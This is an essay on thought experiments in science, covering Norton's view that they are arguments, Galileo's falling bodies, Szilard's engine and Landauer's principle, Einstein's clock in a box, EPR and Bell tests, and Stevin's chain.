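Lombrozo's example of the tilted cups is better evidence against the thesis about discovery. People who had mostly judged wrongly still tilted the cups correctly, and it would be odd to say that they were carrying out an argument whose conclusion they rejected when asked. Norton grants that the thesis about discovery is partly a matter for psychologists, and that even without it, the thesis about justification would strongly restrict thought experiments.

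Each of Norton's rivals claims that thought experiments have something that arguments lack, which Norton calls factor X. He replies that thought experiments don't have it, that arguments can have it too, that it makes no difference to what we are justified in believing, or that nobody could use it reliably. Against Brown, he denies that there is a realm of laws to perceive, and adds that if there were one, arguing might be the way to perceive it. He also objects that we couldn't tell a true perception of a law from a false one. We know that dim light impairs eyesight and that covering one eye spoils our sense of depth, but we have no such knowledge about perceiving laws.

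This method makes Norton's position hard to refute, partly because he defines an argument very broadly. He counts any system of templates with slots for variable content as a logic, and he expects every reliable thought experiment to turn out to use one. So his view excludes fewer ways of thinking than it first seems to. It still excludes learning about the world from premises that contain nothing about the world, and that is where he and Brown really differ.

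### A change of concepts

In 1964, Thomas Kuhn asked how familiar data could lead to new knowledge. Part of his answer was that scientists can learn from a thought experiment that their concepts don't fit together. He discussed cases in which Galileo made followers of Aristotle separate average speed from speed at an instant. Suppose one cyclist finishes a mile sooner than another, but the second is moving faster at the finish line. Someone with only one idea of "faster" has to say each cyclist is faster than the other. Separating the two ideas removes the contradiction without any new measurement.

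But Kuhn thought the lesson was about more than concepts. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wrote that thought experiments can reveal "nature's failure to conform to a previously held set of expectations" and suggest how to revise the theory. The cyclists show how this is possible. People had seen races in which one competitor took the lead and another finished more strongly, but they hadn't noticed that their way of speaking couldn't describe such races.

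Gendler applies a similar idea to falling bodies in *Galileo and the Indispensability of Scientific Thought Experiment* (1998). She argues that reasoning about particular things in an imagined scene can justify conclusions that a straightforward argument from the same information could not. A follower of Aristotle could avoid the contradiction in several ways. For example, he could say that two balls on a string are still two bodies, each with its own weight and natural speed, and become one heavier body only if they are melted together. This is logically consistent, but anyone who imagines tying the balls more and more tightly will find it hard to believe that they suddenly speed up once they count as one body. According to Norton, Gendler thinks that readers contribute something by asking themselves what they would say or expect in that situation.

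Norton replies that plain arguments can change concepts too, and his main example is Russell's paradox. Mathematicians once assumed that every property defines a set, the set of things that have the property. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, then it isn't, and if it isn't, then it is. Mathematicians had to give up the assumption, and with it their idea of what a set was, though nobody had imagined a physical scene. Norton agrees that logic doesn't determine which belief to give up, but he doubts that imagination is a better guide. He gives a case from relativity in which the imagined scene strongly suggests rejecting the wrong assumption.

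Russell's paradox does show that an argument can overturn a concept, but it may not answer Gendler's point about the string. There, the reader seems to supply an unstated premise, that how firmly two bodies are joined makes no difference to how they fall. A plain argument that includes this premise works as well as the imagined scene, and a follower of Aristotle who doesn't accept it can avoid the conclusion of both. The scene may be the best way to get a reader to think of the premise, but it can't make the premise true.

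The premise is false in air. El Skaf describes an analysis by David Atkinson and Jeanne Peijnenburg of two lead spheres of different sizes that have reached their final, steady speeds. Tied side by side, the spheres fall at a speed between their two speeds. Melted into a single sphere, they fall faster than either, because one large sphere has less surface for the air to act on than the two separate spheres. Galileo's readers were right to ignore this only because the effect is small for heavy balls, and if they knew this, they knew it from experience.

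### Memory and mental models

The physicist Ernst Mach, who made thought experiments a subject of study around 1900, argued that they draw on "instinctive knowledge", experience that people have absorbed without putting it into words. In one of his examples, we picture a stone that falls to the ground, then imagine raising it little by little until it is as high as the moon. We would still expect it to fall to some degree, and since the moon is in effect a great many stones, the moon should be falling toward the Earth too. This conclusion extends a familiar pattern to a height from which nobody has dropped a stone.

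Galileo's writings support this account. He first used the argument about falling bodies in *De Motu*, an unpublished manuscript from about 1590. According to El Skaf, he defended the premise about intermediate speed there with everyday examples. Wood falls faster than an inflated bladder, so the two tied together should fall at a speed in between. An inflated bladder also rises through water faster than a piece of wax, so the two tied together should rise at a speed in between. In his 1638 book, Galileo replaced these examples with a general principle that each falling body has a definite speed fixed by nature, so a reader of that book could easily miss how much the premise depended on watching things fall and float.

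Nancy Nersessian explains thought experiments in terms of mental models, the internal layouts that some psychologists think people build when they understand a description. If someone tells us that a fork is to the left of a plate and a knife is to its right, we can picture the table and see that the fork is to the left of the knife. In the same way, a reader of Galileo might build a model of two balls tied together and watch how they move.

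A mental model is only as reliable as the experience behind it, however. Norton imagines a fast electric motor driving a generator that feeds current back to the motor. He pictures a shiny brass meter showing power to spare, which would violate the conservation of energy. Picturing the machine in detail does not make it possible. He accepts that a mental model could be reliable if its structure matched the world's, but then the structure would work like a rule of inference, and he would count using it as a kind of argument.

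Mach and Nersessian seem to describe what people do when they imagine the falling balls more accurately than Norton does. But all three agree that the knowledge comes from the reader's earlier experience of how bodies move, and on all three accounts the conclusion is no more secure than that experience. This is much the same as what Lombrozo means by turning information into a form the thinker can use.

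### A field where the argument fails

We can test the constructive step by using the same reasoning in a case where we know that the conclusion is false. Take two electrically charged bodies far from any planet, in a uniform electric field of strength E. The force on a body is its charge times the field, and its acceleration is this force divided by its mass:

a = qE/m

Suppose the first body has a charge of 4 and a mass of 2, so it accelerates at 2E, and the second has a charge of 1 and a mass of 1, so it accelerates at E. Someone who had noticed only that bodies with more charge tend to speed up faster might think that acceleration increases with charge and depends on nothing else. If we tie the bodies together, the second should hold the first back, so the pair should accelerate at less than 2E. But the pair has a charge of 5, so by this theory it should accelerate at more than 2E. This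 is Galileo's contradiction again, and it correctly refutes the theory.

If the constructive step were also sound, all charged bodies would accelerate alike. They don't, since these two accelerate at 2E and 1E. The pair has a total charge of 5 and a total mass of 3, so its acceleration is:

(4 + 1)E / (2 + 1) = 5E/3, or about 1.67E

This happens because the string pulls the first body back and the second body forward, each with a force of 2E/3. That leaves a net force of 10E/3 on a mass of 2 and 5E/3 on a mass of 1, so both accelerate at 5E/3. The two charges also repel each other, but those forces cancel for the pair as a whole. The case is consistent, even though the bodies would accelerate at different rates without the string.

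The contradiction disappears because acceleration depends on both charge and mass, and both add when we join the bodies. If two fractions are unequal and all the numbers are positive, adding the numerators and adding the denominators always gives a fraction in between. So the joined pair will have an intermediate acceleration whether the two bodies' own accelerations are very different or nearly the same, and thinking about the string can't tell us which is the case.

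A similar example shows how little the destructive step rules out. Two balls of the same size, with weights of 8 and 4, sink slowly through thick syrup. Each soon reaches a steady speed equal to its weight divided by a drag coefficient, which depends on its size and shape. (This ignores buoyancy and any effect of one ball on the flow around the other.) If the coefficient is 1 for each ball, the speeds are 8 and 4, in proportion to the weights, as in Aristotle's rule. The tied pair has a weight of 12 and a drag coefficient of 2, so it sinks at 6. The pair is heavier than either ball but sinks more slowly than the heavier one. This is not a contradiction, because the rule holds only for bodies of equal size and the pair is bigger.

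Norton makes the same point about falling through air. If the slower body is a parachute of thin gold leaf and the faster one is a gold nugget, the parachute will slow the nugget down. The two together weigh more than the nugget, but they need not fall faster, because they have a different shape. Schrenk (2004), in *Galileo vs. Aristotle on Free Falling Bodies*, goes further and doubts that Galileo's argument either refutes Aristotle or establishes that all bodies fall alike. The first doubt seems too strong if Aristotle's rule is meant to cover every body whatever its size and shape, but it is reasonable if the rule is more modest.

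Gravity differs from the electric field in one respect. A body's weight is the force that makes it fall, and its mass is what resists the acceleration. For all ordinary bodies, weight is proportional to mass, so the ratio between them is always the same. If g is the strength of gravity, the weight is mg, and the acceleration is:

mg/m = g

Because weight is proportional to mass, mass cancels out when we calculate a falling body's acceleration, so all bodies at the same place in a vacuum fall at the same rate. This isn't logically necessary, because weight might not have been proportional to mass, just as electric charge isn't.

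The argument is stronger for bodies made of the same material. A two-pound iron ball is two one-pound iron balls joined together, so in a vacuum it ought to fall at the same speed as they do, whatever property of iron determines that speed. The same is true of charged bodies if we make a large one by joining identical small ones. But the argument gives no reason to expect a ball of gold to fall at the same speed as a ball of wood.

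### What Galileo believed in 1590

Galileo stated the conclusion only for bodies of the same material, a restriction that many philosophers leave out. Camilleri (2015) complains that philosophers have analyzed the logic of Galileo's thought experiments while ignoring the historical setting in which he used them. In this case, the history is the best evidence of what the argument can establish.

In *De Motu*, Galileo used the argument about the tied bodies but held a false theory of fall. El Skaf explains that Galileo thought a body's speed depended on its specific weight (the weight of a given volume of the material) minus the specific weight of the medium. A body of specific weight 8 would fall at a speed of 2 through a medium of specific weight 6, and at a speed of 4 through a medium of specific weight 4. In a vacuum there would be nothing to subtract, so its speed would be 8, and gold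 would fall faster than silver.

The thought experiment does not contradict this theory. If we join a piece of gold to a piece of silver, the specific weight of the whole lies between those of the two metals, so the theory predicts a speed between theirs. Galileo had the argument that supposedly reveals the law of equal fall, yet for some time he held a theory incompatible with that law without contradicting himself. If the argument had let him perceive the law, as Brown suggests, it is hard to see how he could have missed it.

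By 1638 Galileo had changed his mind about how a body's material affects its fall, partly because of observation. He reported that balls of gold, lead, copper and stone fall through air at very nearly the same speed, so that in a fall of 100 cubits gold would beat copper by less than four fingers. The differences are much larger in denser media, and in mercury gold sinks while most metals float. Since the differences shrink as the medium gets thinner, he judged it "highly probable" that they would vanish in a vacuum. El Skaf notes that this trend doesn't rule out Galileo's earlier theory, because a small difference could remain in a vacuum.

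So Galileo added an argument about an inflated bladder and a piece of lead of the same size. Over the first few cubits, the lead falls less than twice as fast as the bladder, but over a long drop the ratio keeps growing. Galileo reasoned that specific weight could not explain this, because it stays the same throughout the fall, but air resistance could, because it increases with speed. He also proposed a test with pendulums. A short fall is too quick to compare by eye, but equal bobs of different materials on strings repeat it many times, so even a slight difference would add up.

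### Experiments on equal fall

Other people also looked. By 1605, the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin had reported dropping two balls, one ten times as heavy as the other, about 30 feet onto a plank. He heard what seemed like a single sound when they landed. Isaac Newton later compared pendulums filled with gold, silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, wood, water and wheat. He found no difference between them, and estimated that he would have noticed a difference of one part in a thousand.

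In the 1980s, some physicists proposed a "fifth force" that would make bodies fall at slightly different rates depending on their chemical composition. Brown asks readers, as an exercise, whether Galileo's style of argument would work against it and whether being made of aluminum is an extensive property. The argument would not work in general, because a block that is half aluminum and half copper could fall at an intermediate rate, as the charged pair does. We can find out only by experiment whether such a force exists.

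The French satellite MICROSCOPE, in orbit from 2016 to 2018, compared how two hollow cylinders fell, one made of a titanium alloy and the other of a platinum alloy. A body in orbit is constantly falling around the Earth, so the cylinders could fall together for months with almost no air to disturb them. Electrodes held them in position, and the researchers looked for any difference in the forces needed to keep them there. In the final result, published in *MICROSCOPE Mission*, Touboul, Métris, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022) found no difference between the two accelerations, with a combined uncertainty of about 2.7 parts in a million billion. A difference of that size would separate two bodies dropped side by side from five meters by about the width of a lead atom's nucleus.

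## How have thought experiments misled careful thinkers?

Anyone who doubted Galileo's conclusion could test it by dropping two balls. Many thought experiments can't be checked this way, and Norton complains that supporters of almost every scientific theory, including very bad ones, have easily found a thought experiment to support it. He collects pairs in which one thought experiment supports a claim and another supports its opposite, so at least one of each pair must be wrong. Norton thinks a good theory of thought experiments should help us find the mistake within the imagined case, without first learning the right answer from another source.

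### Is the universe finite?

Aristotle believed that the whole universe rotates around its center, and in *On the Heavens* he argued that it must therefore be finite. If it were infinite, a line could run from the center outward forever and turn with everything else. A second infinite line could stand still some distance from the center. At one instant the two lines would be parallel, and soon afterward they would cross. But there is no first angle at which they cross. If they cross at 20 degrees, they had already crossed at 10, and the same reasoning rules out every other angle above zero. Aristotle concluded that the turning line could never cross the fixed one, which is impossible, so the universe can't be infinite.

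The argument is persuasive because nearly every step is correct, and because a question that begins with "when" seems to require an answer. But Aristotle wrongly assumes that if two lines come to cross, there must be a first moment at which they do. There is only a last moment at which they don't, just as there is no smallest number greater than zero. If the fixed line passes one meter from the center, the crossing point is 5.7 meters along it when the pointer has turned 10 degrees past parallel, 57 meters along at 1 degree, and 573 meters along at a tenth of a degree. This distance grows without limit as the angle shrinks toward zero, so there is no first crossing point either.

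Further thought was enough to expose this error. Norton notes that the argument seems to work just as well with a rotating pointer as with a rotating universe. But then it would also rule out infinite lines in ordinary geometry, where they cause no trouble. Aristotle might have caught the mistake himself, because he argues in his *Physics* that a change has no first moment.

Archytas, a Pythagorean philosopher of about the same period, reached the opposite conclusion. He imagined going to the edge of the universe and stretching out his hand. He thought it would be absurd if he couldn't, but if he could, something must lie beyond the edge, either a body or empty place. The Roman poet Lucretius imagined throwing a spear instead. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, if the spear flies on, there is no boundary there, and if it bounces back, whatever stopped it must itself be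 in space. Either way, space has no edge, so it is infinite.

Norton suggests that this thought experiment convinces us through something we know but have never put into words. No boundary in space has ever stopped us unless something was already on the other side. But the hand and the spear show at most that space has no edge. To conclude that it is infinite, we must also assume that anything finite has an edge, and a circle and the surface of the Earth are both finite without having one. Three-dimensional space could close on itself in the same way. People also found this error by reasoning, but it took a very long time. In 1854 the mathematician Bernhard Riemann distinguished a space without boundaries from an infinite one, and in 1917 Einstein proposed a universe that was finite and had no edge.

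Astronomers still don't know whether the universe is finite or infinite. It must be one or the other, so one of these two faulty arguments has a true conclusion. But people who believe that conclusion because of the argument don't know that it's true.

### A rotor that lifts without turning

Norton's next pair is about a helicopter rotor, which produces lift by pushing air down. If it moves a mass m of air each second at speed v, the lift is mv. Suppose the speed of the air is proportional to how fast the rotor turns. A rotor with twice the radius sweeps four times the area, so at the same rate of turning it would move 4m each second at speed v. If it turns half as fast, the air moves at v/2, the mass per second falls to 2m, and the lift is 2m × v/2, which is mv again.

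We can repeat this doubling as often as we like. After ten doublings the rotor is 1,024 times as wide and turns at 1/1,024 of the speed, with the same lift. In the limit, an infinitely wide rotor holds up the helicopter while standing still. It needs no power, because the power required halves at every step. But we could also start with a rotor at rest. It produces no lift, and doubling its width doesn't change that, so an infinitely wide rotor at rest produces no lift.

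According to Norton, the first version fails because its limit isn't a possible physical system. Lift requires a current of air, and in the limit there is none. The version is still tempting because each doubling is correct, and we naturally expect whatever stays the same at every step to be the same at the end.

On these assumptions, lift is proportional to the square of the radius times the square of the rate of turning. If the rate halves each time the radius doubles, the lift stays constant. If the rate falls to a quarter, the lift shrinks toward zero, and if the rate falls only by a factor of √2, the lift doubles every time. All three sequences lead to an infinitely wide rotor at rest, but the lift depends on the sequence, so we can't infer the final rotor's lift from any one of them.

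### Three circumferences for one disk

In 1912, while working toward his general theory of relativity, Einstein imagined measuring a rapidly rotating disk with small rods. According to special relativity, a moving object is shorter in the direction of its motion but not across it, an effect called Lorentz contraction. Suppose the disk is 100 rods across and its rim moves at 60% of the speed of light, which shortens a rod lying along the rim to 80% of its length. Rods laid along a diameter keep their length. In Euclidean geometry, about 314 rods would fit around the rim, but because each is shortened, it takes about 393. The circumference is more than π times the diameter, so the geometry on the disk isn't Euclidean.

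In a 1919 letter to Einstein, the philosopher Joseph Petzoldt pictured the disk differently, as a set of concentric rings. Each ring moves along its own length, so the outermost should shrink to 80% of that length, and its circumference should be only 251 rods. In a third version, which Vladimir Varićak examined in 1911, someone copies distance marks from the spinning disk onto a stationary sheet of tracing paper, all at one instant. The paper is flat and Euclidean, so the circumference is 314 rods.

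All three arguments seem to apply the same well-tested theory to the same object, so it is hard to tell at once which is wrong. Norton finds the false premise in the second. Nobody could set a rigid ring spinning and keep it rigid, because the contraction would shatter it. The outer ring's material must stretch by a quarter for the ring to keep fitting around the disk, and someone who then laid rods along it would count 393. The tracing paper correctly records the rim as a stationary person measures it, but Einstein had asked what a person on the disk would measure.

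Einstein's version of the spinning-disk thought experiment held up and helped lead him to a theory of gravity in which space need not be Euclidean. Physicists sorted out the three answers about the disk by reasoning from special relativity, without needing an actual disk spinning at 60% of the speed of light.

### An engine with one molecule

The rotor and the disk have misled few people for long. But Szilard's engine has shaped physicists' thinking for almost a century, and they still disagree about what is wrong with it.

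Its ancestor is a thought experiment that James Clerk Maxwell described in 1867. A tiny being watches the molecules of a gas in a divided container and opens a hole in the dividing wall at the right moments, so that fast molecules collect on one side and slow ones on the other. One side grows hotter and the other colder, although the being does no work. This would violate the second law of thermodynamics, by which the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. (Entropy measures roughly how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what we can see of a system.) According to *Exorcist XIV* (Earman and Norton, 1998), Maxwell saw the being, later called his demon, as a helpful way to show that the law holds only with very high probability, just as someone who throws a tumblerful of water into the sea will almost certainly never get the same tumblerful back.

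The demon began to look like a threat to the second law after 1905, when Einstein explained Brownian motion, the jiggling of tiny particles in water, as the effect of molecular collisions. Whenever the collisions happen to lift a particle, a little heat has turned entirely into work. Marian Smoluchowski argued in 1912 that a machine couldn't save up these small violations of the law. He considered a trapdoor on a weak spring, meant to let molecules through in only one direction. A trapdoor light enough for one molecule to push open would have heat of its own, which would make it flap so wildly that molecules could pass both ways. He was less sure about a device with an intelligent operator, and the physicist Leo Szilard took up that case in 1929.

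Szilard's engine is a box of volume V that contains a single molecule and stays in contact with surroundings at temperature T. The operator slides a partition into the middle, which confines the molecule to one half. The entropy of such a gas varies as k log (volume), where k is Boltzmann's constant and the logarithm is natural, so it changes by:

ΔS = k log (V/2) − k log V = −k log 2, or about −0.69k

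The operator finds out which half the molecule is in and connects a weight to the partition accordingly. The molecule keeps hitting the partition and drives it into the empty half, which raises the weight. Since the pressure of the gas is kT/V, the work it does is:

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV, from V/2 to V, = kT log 2

Heat from the surroundings replaces the energy that the molecule loses. The operator then removes the partition, and the gas returns to its initial state. The weight is now higher, and the surroundings have lost kT log 2 of heat and therefore k log 2 of entropy. At room temperature each cycle yields only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but the operator can seemingly repeat the cycle forever.

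### A cost of measuring, then a cost of forgetting

Szilard concluded that the second law was safe because finding out where the molecule is must create, on average, at least k log 2 of entropy. Norton, in *The Worst Thought Experiment*, points out that Szilard first calculated this figure by assuming that the law holds. To avoid arguing in a circle, Szilard also analyzed a particular measuring scheme, but later writers found it hard to follow and it played no part in later work. His conclusion still spread, and John von Neumann endorsed it in his 1932 textbook on quantum mechanics. Around 1950 Léon Brillouin added that a demon would need light to see a molecule, and that any light bright enough to stand out against the thermal glow of the box would create too much entropy for the demon to violate the second law.

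Part of its appeal was that the operator has to distinguish two possibilities, left and right, which seemed to match the 2 in k log 2. Shannon's theory later made the match look better, because the choice between left and right is exactly one bit, and his formula has the same form as the one for thermodynamic entropy.

The explanation changed after 1961, when Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, proposed what is now called Landauer's principle: erasing a memory with n possible states must create at least k log n of entropy in the surroundings. His colleague Charles Bennett applied it to the demon. Bennett argued that a measurement need not create any entropy, but that the demon must keep a record of "left" or "right" and clear it before the next cycle. Clearing it creates k log 2 of entropy, exactly the amount the engine had removed. Jeffrey Bub defends Bennett's account in *Maxwell's demon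 and the thermodynamics of computation*, and *Coarse-grained entropy balance of the Szilard engine* (2025) describes it as widely accepted among physicists.

Norton finds this change revealing because no new experiment prompted it. For decades, leading physicists thought the engine showed that measuring must create k log 2 of entropy. Another group then thought it showed that measuring need not, so at least one group misread the thought experiment. *Capturing the Demon in Szilard's Engine* (2025) questions whether even the newer accounts are complete, objecting that erasing the record still leaves the piston out of its starting position.

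### What the engine leaves out

In Norton's view, Szilard's thought experiment was faulty before anyone asked which step creates entropy. The engine works only because a gas of one molecule fluctuates enormously, filling the whole box at one moment and half of it at the next. The partition, the weight and the coupling belong to the same tiny machine at the same temperature, so they should fluctuate too, but Szilard and his successors ignored their fluctuations.

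The partition, for example, must have an average thermal energy of kT/2. Its energy of motion is mv²/2, so the lighter it is, the faster it jiggles. A partition as light as a nitrogen molecule would move at about 300 meters a second at room temperature. People who describe the engine often make the partition massless so that moving it takes no work, but as its mass approaches zero, its speed grows without limit. Szilard suggested imagining a heavy, fast-moving piston whose thermal motion would be negligible. Norton replies that such a piston is far from equilibrium, while the engine needs every step to be gentle enough to waste nothing.

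Norton also derives a general price for getting any molecular-scale step to finish. If P_fin is the probability that the system is in the intended final state and P_init is the probability that a fluctuation has carried it back to the start, the entropy required is:

ΔS = k log (P_fin / P_init)

For a step to have 20 to 1 odds of finishing, it must create k log 20, or about 3k, of entropy. That is more than four times the entropy reduction expected from the whole cycle, and each step must create this much, including inserting the partition, attaching the weight and the expansion. Norton (2026) gives another illustration in *Thermodynamics not Information and Computation defeats Maxwell's Demon*. The molecule should take in 0.69kT of heat during the expansion, but its energy constantly fluctuates by about 1.2kT anyway.

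Norton's other complaint is that physicists took a special case as typical. The k log 2 of entropy in the box happens to equal the entropy assigned to one bit of information, and they inferred that every possible demon fails because it must process information. But Smoluchowski's trapdoor doesn't obviously collect or erase any information, and its own jiggling explains why it fails. Norton prefers a proof that covers all demons at once. It relies on Joseph Liouville's theorem in mechanics, which implies that the range of states open to a closed system keeps the same volume as the system evolves, whereas a demon would have to shrink it. He also thinks that the matching formulas mean different things. A probability of one half describes a molecule that keeps moving between the two sides in the gas, but in a memory it describes our ignorance about which side a molecule is fixed on.

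Norton blames the conventions of storytelling for so many able people accepting Szilard's scene. In one of Einstein's thought experiments, a being pulls a chest through empty space by a rope. Nobody objects that no such being exists, because its existence doesn't matter to the point. Readers gave Szilard the same benefit of the doubt about his partition, even though an objection there would have mattered.

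### The reply from Landauer's defenders

Earman and Norton put their objection as a dilemma. If defenders assume that the demon obeys the second law, it follows at once that the demon fails, and information adds nothing fundamental. If they don't assume this, they need independent evidence for a new principle that connects information with entropy. *Too Good to Be True* (Norton, 2026) reports that Bennett accepted the first option but argued that Landauer's principle is still useful because it corrects students' mistaken belief that every act of information processing unavoidably dissipates about kT of energy.

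Ladyman and Robertson (2013), in *Landauer Defended*, stand by an earlier proof that anyone who could break the principle could build a machine that breaks the second law. Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, goes further and proves a version of the principle from statistical mechanics, without ignoring fluctuations and without taking the second law as a separate assumption. Consider any process that takes each of n distinguishable states to the same final state, and let δ₁ to δₙ be the entropy it dissipates in each case. Myrvold proves that:

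e^(−δ₁/k) + e^(−δ₂/k) + … + e^(−δₙ/k) ≤ 1

For a memory with two states, this means that if both cases produce the same entropy, each produces at least k log 2, averaged over many runs. A designer could reduce one average to 0.1k, but the other would then be at least 2.35k. Myrvold borrows Szilard's comparison of nature to a casino, where a gambler can win occasionally but can't have a winning system.

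Myrvold and Norton concluded that they could both be right, though their claims seem to conflict. In a joint statement, *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin'…"* (2023), they explain that Norton counts the entropy created by everything involved, including any machinery that changes the forces on the system. Myrvold deliberately leaves that machinery out to isolate the entropy created by sending several states to one.

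*Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues, 2012) also provides experimental evidence. The researchers made a one-bit memory from a glass bead two micrometers wide, suspended in water. A laser switching rapidly between two points held the bead in either a left-hand or a right-hand well, which stood for 0 and 1. To erase the bit, they lowered the barrier between the wells, pushed the bead toward the right with a slowly growing force, and raised the barrier again, so that the bead ended on the right wherever it had started. They tracked the bead with a fast camera and averaged the heat it released, typically over more than 600 cycles. In some single runs the heat was below Landauer's limit, and could even be negative. But as the researchers made the erasure slower, the average fell and leveled off at the limit.

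Norton denies that this confirms the principle. I think it is good evidence that resetting such a bit releases at least the predicted heat on average, as Myrvold's proof would also lead us to expect. It is much weaker evidence about why demons fail, because the researchers measured the heat released by the bead but didn't count the energy used to run the laser and the motor. The laser alone delivered at least 15 milliwatts, which over 25 seconds is about a hundred billion billion times Landauer's limit, though a better apparatus might use far less. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) reports that a working version of Szilard's engine, which uses a single electron, extracted kT log 2 of work per bit with a fidelity of 75%. That engine does turn information into work, but the same caution applies because the apparatus around the electron also uses energy.

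### Einstein's clock in a box

At a conference in Brussels in 1930, Einstein described a box full of light with a shutter in one wall. A clock inside opens the shutter for an instant at a chosen time, and a single photon escapes. The experimenter weighs the box before and after. Because energy and mass are related by E = mc², the lost weight gives the photon's energy. The experimenter would then know both the photon's energy and its escape time as exactly as desired. Quantum mechanics forbids this, since the product of the uncertainties in energy and time can't be much smaller than Planck's constant.

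The scene was alarming because its parts were so ordinary. The clock fixes the time, and the weighing can take as long as the experimenter likes. The physicist Léon Rosenfeld later recalled that Niels Bohr spent an unhappy evening over it and had an answer the next morning. Bohr published his own account of the reply in 1949. To weigh the box, someone must hang it from something like a spring and read its height. If the reading is accurate to Δq, quantum mechanics makes the momentum of the box uncertain by about h/Δq. To detect a difference in mass of Δm over a weighing time T, this must be less than the momentum that gravity would give to that mass, which is gTΔm. So:

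h/Δq < gTΔm

But a clock's rate depends on its height in a gravitational field. If the height is uncertain by Δq, then over the time T the clock's reading becomes uncertain by:

ΔT = TgΔq/c²

Combining the two gives ΔT > h/(c²Δm). Since c²Δm is the uncertainty in energy, the product of the energy and time uncertainties is greater than h after all. The false premise was that weighing the box would not affect the clock. Bohr found this error by reasoning, using an effect that Einstein had discovered.

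Norton uses the case to answer the philosopher Michael Bishop, who had argued that thought experiments can't be arguments because Einstein and Bohr drew two different arguments from the same thought experiment. Norton replies that there were two thought experiments, because Einstein's clock kept time as clocks do in classical physics and Bohr's as they do in general relativity.

Historians disagree about what Einstein was trying to prove. In July 1931 his friend Paul Ehrenfest wrote to Bohr that Einstein no longer doubted the uncertainty relations and had invented the box for a different purpose. Once the photon is far away, the experimenter can still choose whether to weigh the box or read its clock, and so predict either the photon's energy or its time of arrival without touching it. Don Howard, a historian and philosopher of physics, takes the letter as a sign that Einstein was already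 thinking about separated systems in 1930. If so, the argument Bohr refuted was not quite the one Einstein had made. But Ehrenfest wrote months after Bohr's reply, and Einstein could have changed his purpose in the meantime.

### Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen

In 1935, Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen published an argument about two particles that interact and then fly apart. The particles' positions remain correlated, and so do their momenta. An experimenter can measure either the position or the momentum of the first particle and predict the same quantity for the second with certainty. The second particle is far away, so neither measurement should disturb it. The three argued that if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the particle, then something real in the particle corresponds to that quantity. The second particle must therefore have both a position and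 a momentum. Quantum mechanics never assigns it exact values of both, so they concluded that quantum mechanics is an incomplete description of the world.

Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen reasoned carefully in their 1935 paper. They relied on correlations that quantum mechanics itself predicts, and their other assumptions were close to common sense. Bohr replied within months, but he didn't find an error that everyone could recognize, and for almost thirty years there seemed to be no way to test the matter.

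In 1964 the physicist John Bell found one. The version that experimenters now use dates from 1969 and involves measurements with only two possible results, +1 and −1. One experimenter chooses between two settings for the first particle, and another chooses between two settings for the second. Suppose that each particle carries a ready-made answer for each setting, as the argument of 1935 would suggest, and that neither choice affects the other particle. Call the answers A and A′ for the first particle and B and B′ for the second. Then consider:

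AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one of the brackets is 0 and the other is 2 or −2. The whole expression is therefore always 2 or −2, and its average over many pairs can't be greater than 2. But quantum mechanics predicts that, with well-chosen settings, each of the four terms contributes 1/√2 to the average. The total is then 4/√2 = 2√2, or about 2.83, which is the most any quantum system can reach.

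Experiments from the 1970s on gave results above Bell's limit of 2, but they left loopholes. In some, a signal might have passed from one side to the other in time to affect the result. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and those they caught might not have been typical. Bas Hensen and colleagues in Delft closed both loopholes in one experiment in 2015. They used electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometers apart, finished each measurement before light could cross that distance, and counted every trial. Over 245 trials the result was 2.42, with an uncertainty of 0.20. If the assumptions behind Bell's limit were true, the probability of a result this high was at most about 4%. Teams in Boulder and Vienna published much stronger statistical evidence the same year.

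The experiments show that several assumptions can't all be true, but not which one is false. They include the assumptions that what happens in one place can't immediately affect a distant one, and that the experimenters' choices of settings are unconnected to the results that the particles are already set to give. Most physicists who want to keep the second give up some form of the first. The experiments don't show that quantum mechanics is complete. In 1952 David Bohm published a theory that makes the same predictions and gives every particle an exact position, but in it distant particles influence one another instantly. Einstein had hoped for a fuller theory without such influences, and the experiments exclude that kind of theory.

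### Four kinds of failure

The most common failure in these cases is an unstated premise that turns out to be false. Aristotle assumed that a crossing has a first moment, Archytas that a finite space has an edge, Petzoldt that a spinning ring can stay rigid, and Einstein (if Bohr understood him correctly) that a clock keeps its rate while someone weighs it. The 1935 argument also relied on a false premise, but its premises were stated openly, and hardly anyone thought to doubt them.

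A selective idealization is harder to notice because everyone has to simplify. Szilard ignored fluctuations in the apparatus while relying on the same fluctuations to drive the gas. In an illegitimate limit, such as the infinite rotor or the massless partition, every step is correct, but the steps don't describe the end result. Finally, a special case can be mistaken for a general one. Norton accuses everyone who inferred a law about information from one box with two halves of this mistake.

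Further thought exposed nearly all of these errors, although in several cases the person who found the mistake knew something that the person who made it could not have known. Archytas had no geometry of closed spaces, and nobody before Einstein knew that gravity affects clocks. Bohr apparently needed only one night to find a mistake, while the assumption about edges went uncorrected for more than two thousand years. The dispute over Szilard's engine continues after almost a century, despite the experiment with the bead. Only the argument of Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen needed an experiment to refute it. Bell worked out by reasoning what to measure, but results above and below 2 were both logically possible.

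## What makes a thought experiment reliable?

In 1586 the Flemish engineer Simon Stevin published a correct account of how weights balance on slopes, which he reached by imagining a loop of balls draped over a triangular block. His thought experiment relies on an idealized scene and an unproved assumption, as do many that fail, so it is a good case for asking what separates successful thought experiments from failed ones.

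### Stevin's chain

In Stevin's proof, translated in *Inclined plane*, a block stands on a horizontal base and has two sloping sides, one twice as long as the other. A closed loop of fourteen equal, evenly spaced balls hangs over the block, with four on the long slope, two on the short slope and eight underneath. The loop can slide freely.

Suppose the four balls on the long slope pull harder than the two on the short one. The eight balls underneath hang symmetrically, so they pull equally on both sides and can't stop the loop from turning. Once each ball has slid into another's place, the arrangement is the same as at the start, so the loop must slide again and keep turning forever. Stevin calls this absurd. The same reasoning shows that the two balls can't pull harder than the four, so four must balance two, with or without the eight hanging balls.

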